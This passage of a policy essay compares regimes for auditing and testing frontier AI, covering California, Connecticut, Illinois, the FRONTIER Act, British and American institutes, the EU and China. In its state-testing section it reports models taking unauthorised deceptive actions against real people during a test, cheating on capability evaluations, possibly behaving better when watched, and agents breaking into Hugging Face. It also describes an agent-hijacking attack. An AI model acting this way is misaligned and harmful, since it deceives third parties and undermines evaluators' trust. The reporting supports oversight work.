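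The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Registration is therefore a licence in the strict sense, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules. Designation under SB 813 is closer to an accreditation, since it recognises expertise but is not required to practise. Registration seems to depend on supplying information, paying a fee and following rules on independence, rather than on passing a test of skill. If so, California will examine the competence only of auditors that apply to be IVOs.

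The rules on independence also became weaker. An early version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor of a frontier developer would probably check whether the company follows the safety framework that a 2025 California law requires it to publish. ARC's test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself doesn't obviously fit the definition, so a firm could perhaps run such a test without registering.

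#### Who wanted the laws

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. So it has no obvious financial stake, but it is hardly a neutral judge of IVOs because they are its main cause.

Most of the organised opposition came from trade associations, whose members would be audited. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, quotes a letter from four of them opposing AB 1405. The four associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have credentials, a duty of confidentiality and clear standards. The two laws partly provide these. But TechNet, one of the four, also opposed SB 813, arguing that Connecticut and Ohio were pursuing different frameworks and developers might face incompatible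 rules. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing.

Each of these objections is reasonable on its own, but together they would delay outside audits for years. Audits could not start until there were state standards, which could not be set until there were international ones.

OpenAI has supported both voluntary and compulsory auditing. It backed both California laws, neither of which requires it to hire an auditor, but it also backed the compulsory audits in Illinois, as did Anthropic.

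### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom describes these organisations' job more broadly, as verifying models against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. Fathom also says that the pilot is in a second bill, HB 5222, and that this bill passed earlier as the online safety bill.

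According to Fathom, a company that achieves verification gains "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. This is a better reward than California's because the company has to pass verification to get it. CBIA, Connecticut's main business lobby, still listed the pilot among its worries about the bill in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*.

An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to set up reciprocity with other states. The evaluation is badly needed because there is almost no evidence on how IVOs perform. The institute may learn whether IVOs can do the work and what it costs. But because the companies in the pilot will be volunteers, it will learn much less about how IVOs would handle an unwilling developer.

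Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. As the California committee describes it, the Act requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor reports any material departures from the law and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out its safety framework. The developer publishes a summary, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the report.

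The auditor needs no licence but must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". That requirement is familiar in accountancy but vague for AI, which has few accepted standards. Virginia may eventually try licensing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that legislators there told a commission to study how the state could license independent verification organisations. The coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, expects AI auditors to work like accountancy firms, which risk their reputation whenever they sign off a company's books. That risk only encourages careful work if an auditor's mistakes come to light.

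### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

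Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would need relevant experience and no financial interest in the developer, but wouldn't need a licence. A very large developer would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO's check is harder and more important than the audit, because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly. The Commerce Department would, however, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

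The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan is enough. If new abilities or changes to a model undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. It would also look at models that the developer uses only internally.

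#### The standard

Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no numerical limit on that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that the model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

Two competent IVOs could apply what Fathom praises as the bill's "one public standard" to the same model and reach opposite answers. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year, and a developer with more than $5 billion of revenue over three years could easily argue that its model's benefits exceed this. An IVO that compared only the averages would pass the model. Another might reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes and fail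 it. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to decide how much risk to accept, but IVOs would make much of that decision unless the regulations are more specific than the bill.

Measuring the risk is also difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group rather than an audit firm, accepts in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in different expertise. But the Center warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

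#### What happens after a bad report

A bad assessment would not by itself stop a release. The bill would fine very large developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its report. A developer that met these requirements but still had inadequate safeguards would not automatically face a fine, since the bill penalizes breaking one's own framework more directly than having a poor one. The Commerce Department could close this gap, because its regulations would have to cover when corrective action is mandatory.

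The strongest power is for emergencies. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a lower threshold for intervention in a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes. He wrote that testing of frontier models should be mandatory and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. In 2024 Anthropic still thought it unclear what standards would be appropriate. The company would face these tests itself, though it may expect to pass them more easily than some competitors.

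#### What disciplines the auditor

An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer didn't carry out. As with Bova and colleagues' "vigilant" payment, an IVO would do better to report a problem than to miss it. The government could also order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, so it could discover a careless IVO before a disaster. These are probably the best features of the bill, provided the department has staff who know when to use them.

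A careless IVO could lose its licence but would face little other risk. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for this immunity is that a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small testing firm, so few might take the work without it. The insurance approach does the opposite by putting the assessor's own money at stake.

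The bill also depends on a market for IVOs that may not develop. Very large developers would have to use an IVO only from a year after the department licensed the first one able to take clients, so if no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, yet the developers they assess would choose them and presumably pay them. Probably because of these difficulties, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

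If it passed, the Act could displace some of the state schemes. According to a summary by BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. That might include the Illinois audits. The effect on California's rules is less clear because they mostly bind auditors. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, defends the bill's "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

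OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements on the day Newsom signed the California bills, Xinhua reported. The FRONTIER Act is mandatory, but it covers developers based on computing power, revenue and spending, not on what their models can do.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates, which followed on 3 December after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls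 and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

These auditors will be private but unlicensed. The dated commitments don't specify what qualifies an auditor or what it should examine, and the accord sets no date for finishing the work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The whole accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would be breaking a promise to the White House, but it wouldn't be breaking the law.

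The deadlines are also in an odd order, because an audit needs a standard and the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. If the auditors used that month to advise on the standards, they would then be judging the company against rules they had helped to write. Even if they didn't, each company would still set the standard for its own audit, which is the fault Hadfield and Clark found in ISO/IEC 42001.

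The accord does have the advantage of speed. Its auditors could be at work in early 2027, whereas California may not designate an IVO until 2028.

METR's 2026 investigation of OpenAI shows that a private organisation can do serious work without a licence. METR looked into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. SB 813's payment rule would probably allow such credits, as long as they didn't depend on what METR found.

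## Government bodies that test models themselves

METR's investigation of OpenAI relied on the company's cooperation and computing credits. A government tester would not need the credits, and it would not need the cooperation if the law let it compel access. Yet Britain and the United States, which built the first state testing institutes, still depend on developers' consent. The European Union has been able to compel access only since August 2026.

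### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for testing inside government. Jess Whittlestone was then at a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, and Jack Clark, who had proposed regulatory markets with Hadfield, was by then at Anthropic. They argued that AI technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept surprising governments, which had no steady supply of information about AI and relied on occasional meetings of experts. They wanted governments to measure repeatedly what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so as to see what changes.

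Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a one-off academic study, Gender Shades, found that several companies' systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems for the same kind of fault and published 1,200 extra pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

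Whittlestone and Clark thought that governments should do much of the measurement and testing in-house. Government staff would measure what policymakers needed to know, and other departments could draw on their skills. Outside firms and academics could do some of the testing, as long as the government set the aims and kept the core data and tools. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that companies would otherwise pay for measurement bodies that served the companies' commercial interests.

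Government testing is compatible with a regulatory market and may even be necessary for one, because a state testing body is an obvious place to employ the experts who would judge private regulators' work.

In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark limited governments to examining what an ordinary customer could buy, and explicitly ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information. Customer access is enough to find bias in a facial recognition product. It is much less useful for testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, because testers want to know what the model can do before its public release and with its safeguards switched off.

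### The argument

The case for state testing of frontier models has at least four premises:

1. A catastrophe would mostly harm the public, so whoever tests for it should answer to the public.
2. Only the state can compel a developer to hand over a model.
3. Only the state can combine testing with secret intelligence, for instance about how a terrorist group is trying to make a weapon.
4. A state that does its own tests learns enough to regulate well.

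The second premise is true, but it is weak support for using government staff as testers, because a legislature can also force developers to admit a private tester, as the FRONTIER Act would. The premise supports passing a law, but that law could name almost anyone as the tester. The third premise is a better reason to use government staff, since a government can't easily share its intelligence with a firm that developers hire. The other two premises depend on how governments behave in practice.

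The table compares four systems. CAISSI is the current name of the American testing centre.

| | Britain | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | AI Security Institute | CAISSI, with other agencies | AI Office, or experts it appoints | Usually the developer or a firm it hires |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, if the AI Office demands access | Yes, for most public chatbots |
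| What do the tests cover? | Mainly cyber, biology, chemistry, autonomy and safeguards | Mainly cyber, biology and chemical weapons | Systemic risks and compliance | Banned content and refusals |
| Can the state stop a release? | No | Not under the testing agreements | It can restrict or withdraw a model | It can refuse to register a service |

### Britain: testing by consent

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and later named it the Frontier AI Taskforce. That June, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised it early or priority access to their models. In November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

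The AI Security Institute says it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a minister. It is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. It also cannot block a release. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it depends on the developer to act.

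In September 2026, developers seemed to be growing less willing to submit models voluntarily. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Anthropic had told NTIA in 2023 that it wanted governments to play a part in testing, so even a developer that favours state testing in principle may refuse a particular test.

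Voluntary testing has advantages, because a willing developer can explain how its safeguards work, supply versions of the model without them and fix what the testers find. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this kind of work with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer under legal orders might provide the model and very little else. But a test that developers can decline is poor protection against one with something to hide, and the institute can't tell from a refusal whether a developer is hiding something.

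Britain could make access for government testers a condition of selling a model there. But the largest developers are American and might respond by releasing their models later in Britain or not at all. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate, since its work keeps Britain informed about what the US and China are building while calls for regulation are growing.

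British ministers hold a version of the fourth premise. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes building scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". The AI Security Institute has built some of that capability. But after three years of testing, Britain has still not given it a right to see the models, so knowledge does not by itself lead to regulation.

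### The United States: two changes of name

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

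The institute survived, but its mandate changed. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with adversaries' systems and looks for back doors in the latter.

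Another of CAISI's tasks, which the U.S. Department of Commerce had already given it in 2025, is to represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". So the centre both tests American developers and speaks up for them. This is a good reason for someone else to be able to repeat its measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

#### How the centre gets models

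On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because when an ordinary version refuses a question about nerve agents, testers learn that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could answer correctly without it.

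Staff from across government can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This access is the best practical support for the third premise. An expert who knows which step in making a weapon is holding back a real group can check whether a model helps with that step, while a private tester would probably have to guess which step it is.

A month later Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave the security agencies a larger role. It directed officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and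 the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is probably enough for automated cyber tests. It is tight for a trial that compares people attempting a biology task with and without the model, since testers have to recruit participants and give them time to do the task. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens but ordinary hacking skills might never count as "covered". CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

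Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that various officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government can test these without permission once they are public, and CAISI has tested several Chinese ones, but by then it is too late to restrict access to them.

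#### Changing priorities

American policy on testing has changed quickly. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called the May agreements a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. By the end of September, the White House had reached an accord with six companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence might let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards.

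This complicates the first premise. Testers who answer to the public do so through elected politicians, who are entitled to change their minds. A statute would give a testing body some protection, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day but needs Congress to repeal a law. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports.

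#### The state as a customer

Governments also buy AI. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies choose AI products. A buyer's interests partly match the public's, since both want to know about back doors and unreliable behaviour. But a buyer that badly wants a powerful model has less reason to look for faults that would delay it.

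These motives can be hard to separate, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In spring 2026 Anthropic planned to give 70 more organisations access to a preview, and the White House opposed the plan. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, officials cited national security, and also doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The first concern is about protecting the public, and the second is about protecting the government's own access as a customer. The episode also shows that a government can put pressure on a developer without formal power to stop a release.

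### The European Union: testing by compulsion

The EU's AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does so. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026.

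Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can first demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for refusing access alone.

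The second premise therefore holds more firmly in Europe than in Britain or the US. A developer can still refuse, but it has to weigh the consequences.

The Act also set up a scientific panel of independent experts, who cannot have ties to the developers. Stan reports that the Commission appointed 60 of them in June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert can start an evaluation. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to run tests for it. This makes state and independent testing less distinct, because the state can use its power to get the model and then ask a university scientist to examine it.

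The main weakness is that the AI Office may start testing a model after millions of people have begun to use it, because developers do not need the Office's approval before release. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The law does not make clear how far the Commission could insist on examining a model that a company uses only internally. Britain's institute has no legal powers, but it has often seen models earlier than the AI Office could demand to see them.

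Some people want compulsion to start sooner. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI development, and that if they can't see what developers are doing, a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained and released before officials knew it existed. At a minimum, it calls for whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Even so, with compulsory reporting a government would at least know which models to request for testing.

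### What state testers have found

Hadfield and Clark doubted that government engineers could do inventive technical work on regulation. The record of the two institutes is better than that.

#### A hijacked agent

In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web and act for a user, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other safeguards made the flaws useless to an attacker, CyberScoop reported. The testers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique, which corrupts the information an agent works from. This could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI put the attack's success rate at about 50% and said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

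This is the clearest effect on a developer, and it came from expertise rather than legal power. OpenAI had a strong reason to fix a flaw that put its own customers at risk. It is less clear what a developer would do if the only fix were to give up a profitable release.

#### Two years of British tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compiles tests since November 2023. The institute gave successive models similar tasks, which lets it compare them over time. In late 2023, models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, and two years later the best succeeded more than 40% of the time. In cybersecurity, models went from completing tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience to completing some that typically require more than ten years' experience.

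The institute also measured how hard it was to bypass safeguards. The time its experts needed to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute takes some credit for such improvements, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies using the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But developers were already improving their safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the institute.

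In 2026 the institute found that, on cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. No developer has to change anything because of this result, but governments can use it to plan. If a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability today, ministers can expect an open-weight model to have it within about half a year.

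The two institutes also jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes worked quickly, but they had no way to stop Moonshot from releasing the weights, even if the results had been alarming.

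#### A test that went wrong

In July 2026 the British institute ran cyber evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models the internet access a real attacker would have and turned off key safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours.

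The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it reported that it had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its work. The accident shows that testing isn't safe just because the state does it, though private testers and developers had similar accidents that summer. Choosing a tester also means choosing who holds a powerful model with its safeguards off, and nobody outside the institute had the job of approving the test.

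#### Can the results be trusted?

The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may, for example, exploit a fault in the test environment and appear to have solved a problem it could not solve. A careless tester would then overstate its ability.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes how the institute tried to address this by building a simulated working environment and varying the purpose of the research, the type of task, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. None of the models could reliably distinguish the resulting records from those of real use. The work is careful, but it covers only the scenarios the testers thought of.

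None of these published accounts describes a developer cancelling a release because of a state test. Some reports have also come out too late to inform public debate about a release. The AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but the institute dates their joint report to 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model went on sale.

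### China: the state sets the test

In China the state sets the pass criteria, but the developer usually runs the test. Rules in force since August 2023 require most companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. In February 2024 a state-backed standards committee published the technical standard, TC260-003, whose refusal tests Hadfield and Clark describe. A national version took effect in November 2025.

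The 2024 standard lists 31 risks. The developer must write at least 2,000 questions that cover all of them, draw at least 1,000 at random, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. To test refusals, the developer draws at least 300 questions from each of its two banks of 500. It can do this work itself or hire a firm. It then gives the results to the regulator. Officials can also question the model themselves before they register it.

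This system's strengths are that it is compulsory, every developer faces the same pass rates, and the state doesn't need a large laboratory. It also gives officials the power that the British institute lacks, since an unregistered service can't lawfully open to the public. Hadfield and Clark's complaint that Western rules leave "acceptable" undefined doesn't apply to it.

But the developer writes the questions on which it is judged, within the limits of the standard, so it has a reason to choose easy ones. The pass rates also suit some harms much better than others. A model can answer 15 out of 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. If a model answers a dangerous question 5% of the time, and each rewording gives an independent chance, a user who tries 14 rewordings has a 51% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^14). That may be tolerable when the answer is an insult, but not when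 it is a step in making a nerve agent. The standard mostly measures what a model will say, whereas the British and American institutes try to find out what it can do.

China is also a problem for the first premise, because state testers answer to the public only as far as the state does. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, so training a model to refuse to criticize the government helps it pass a state safety test. A government that can block dangerous models can also block ones it dislikes. Democracies can reduce this danger by specifying in law which harms testers may look for and by letting courts review decisions to block a model.

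## University and civil-society researchers as testers

Academics, journalists and civil-society groups who test a system on their own initiative do not answer to developers, who hire private auditors, or to ministers, who control state testing bodies. Raji and colleagues made the fullest case for this kind of testing in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so their examples are mostly hiring software, facial recognition and online advertising.

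### The case for outsiders

A company's own auditors tend to look for problems that worry its customers and regulators. Deborah Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose developers pay attention to the police who buy it rather than to residents of the areas where police use it. An outside group can start from those residents' complaints. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji says outside audits provide "concrete evidence focused on the concerns of an affected population." However, these groups are unelected, and some may overestimate how well they understand the affected people.

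Outside researchers can also publish their findings and check later whether a company has kept its promises. After Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, repeated audits showed that it hadn't.

A hired auditor often has much less freedom. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered the documents for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Employees can be in a worse position still. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. (Google said that one of them, Timnit Gebru, had resigned.)

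Raji and colleagues conclude from cases like HireVue's that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a self-audit when the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has little obligation to act on the findings.

The White House accord comes close to this description, but the FRONTIER Act does not, because the law would set the auditor's task even though developers would choose the auditor. The argument therefore applies to badly designed private audits, not to every audit a developer pays for.

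### Gender Shades and NIST

Gender Shades, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that Whittlestone and Clark cited, is the best-known success of outside testing. It tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin tone, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but the worst product was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time. The researchers needed no special access because anyone could use the products.

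NIST had already been testing face recognition for years, but according to Raji and colleagues, its regular tests did not measure demographic differences until outsiders had exposed the problem. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs and found that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's gender, whereas NIST's regular tests cover software that recognises who someone is, so Buolamwini and Gebru did not themselves discover the hundredfold difference. NIST had also broken down the results of an earlier gender-classification test by country of origin, but included no countries in Africa or the Caribbean. Raji is not a neutral historian, since she has worked with Buolamwini at the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded.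 Still, the order of events suggests that the outsiders pushed NIST into examining such differences properly.

NIST had the staff, the photographs and the developers' cooperation, but it still went years without asking an important question. Even a competent, well-funded government tester can overlook important questions. Once NIST did investigate, it worked on a scale that two academics could not have matched.

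Outsiders may not do as well with frontier models. Gender Shades was cheap because the products were on sale and their errors were easy to see. Testing a model's knowledge of nerve agents takes privileged access and an expert who can tell a workable answer from one that is only plausible. The case suggests that outsiders look at problems beyond cyberattacks and weapons, the main subjects of the British and American institutes, such as bad mental health advice from chatbots. It doesn't show that either institute has missed anything.

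### What auditors reported

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) studied who was doing algorithmic audits and how. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leaders in the field and got 152 responses to an anonymous survey. Fifty-six of the respondents had taken part in an audit.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When 43 auditors were asked for links to their work, they provided only four links to results between them, often because they had promised clients confidentiality. Eighty per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% said the company had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

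The survey also found that no in-house auditors reported lacking access to data or technical details, while 58% of contractors and 50% of outside auditors did. But in-house auditors and contractors saw disclosing results as a barrier, while outside auditors generally did not, and half of the outside auditors said they always disclosed their results.

These percentages come from very small groups. Only 11 respondents called themselves third-party auditors, so "half" of that group is about five people. Most respondents were American, and they mainly looked for bias in systems much simpler than a frontier model. The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

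Of the respondents, 95% wanted compulsory audits, but they ranked accreditation of auditors among the bottom three of 13 possible regulatory measures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues were more favourable to it, recommending formal evaluation of auditors and perhaps accreditation. Existing auditors may have disliked accreditation out of self-interest, since some might not get it.

### Red-teaming in public

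Another way to involve outsiders is to invite a crowd. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2021, Twitter released the code it used to crop users' photographs, and it paid prizes to people who showed that the code was biased. DEF CON hosted a much bigger event in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, such as hacking and misinformation.

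Participants averaged fewer than eight conversations each. This format is good for finding out what goes wrong when many different people use a model, but it is poorly suited to testing an ability that might take an expert weeks to draw out. The developers also provided the models and the organisers chose the topics, so participants had less freedom than Buolamwini and Gebru had.

Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise both events, told a 2024 workshop that normally "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A public event reduces companies' control over grading more than their control over access.

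### What gets in the way

Companies have repeatedly used the law against outside researchers. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups.

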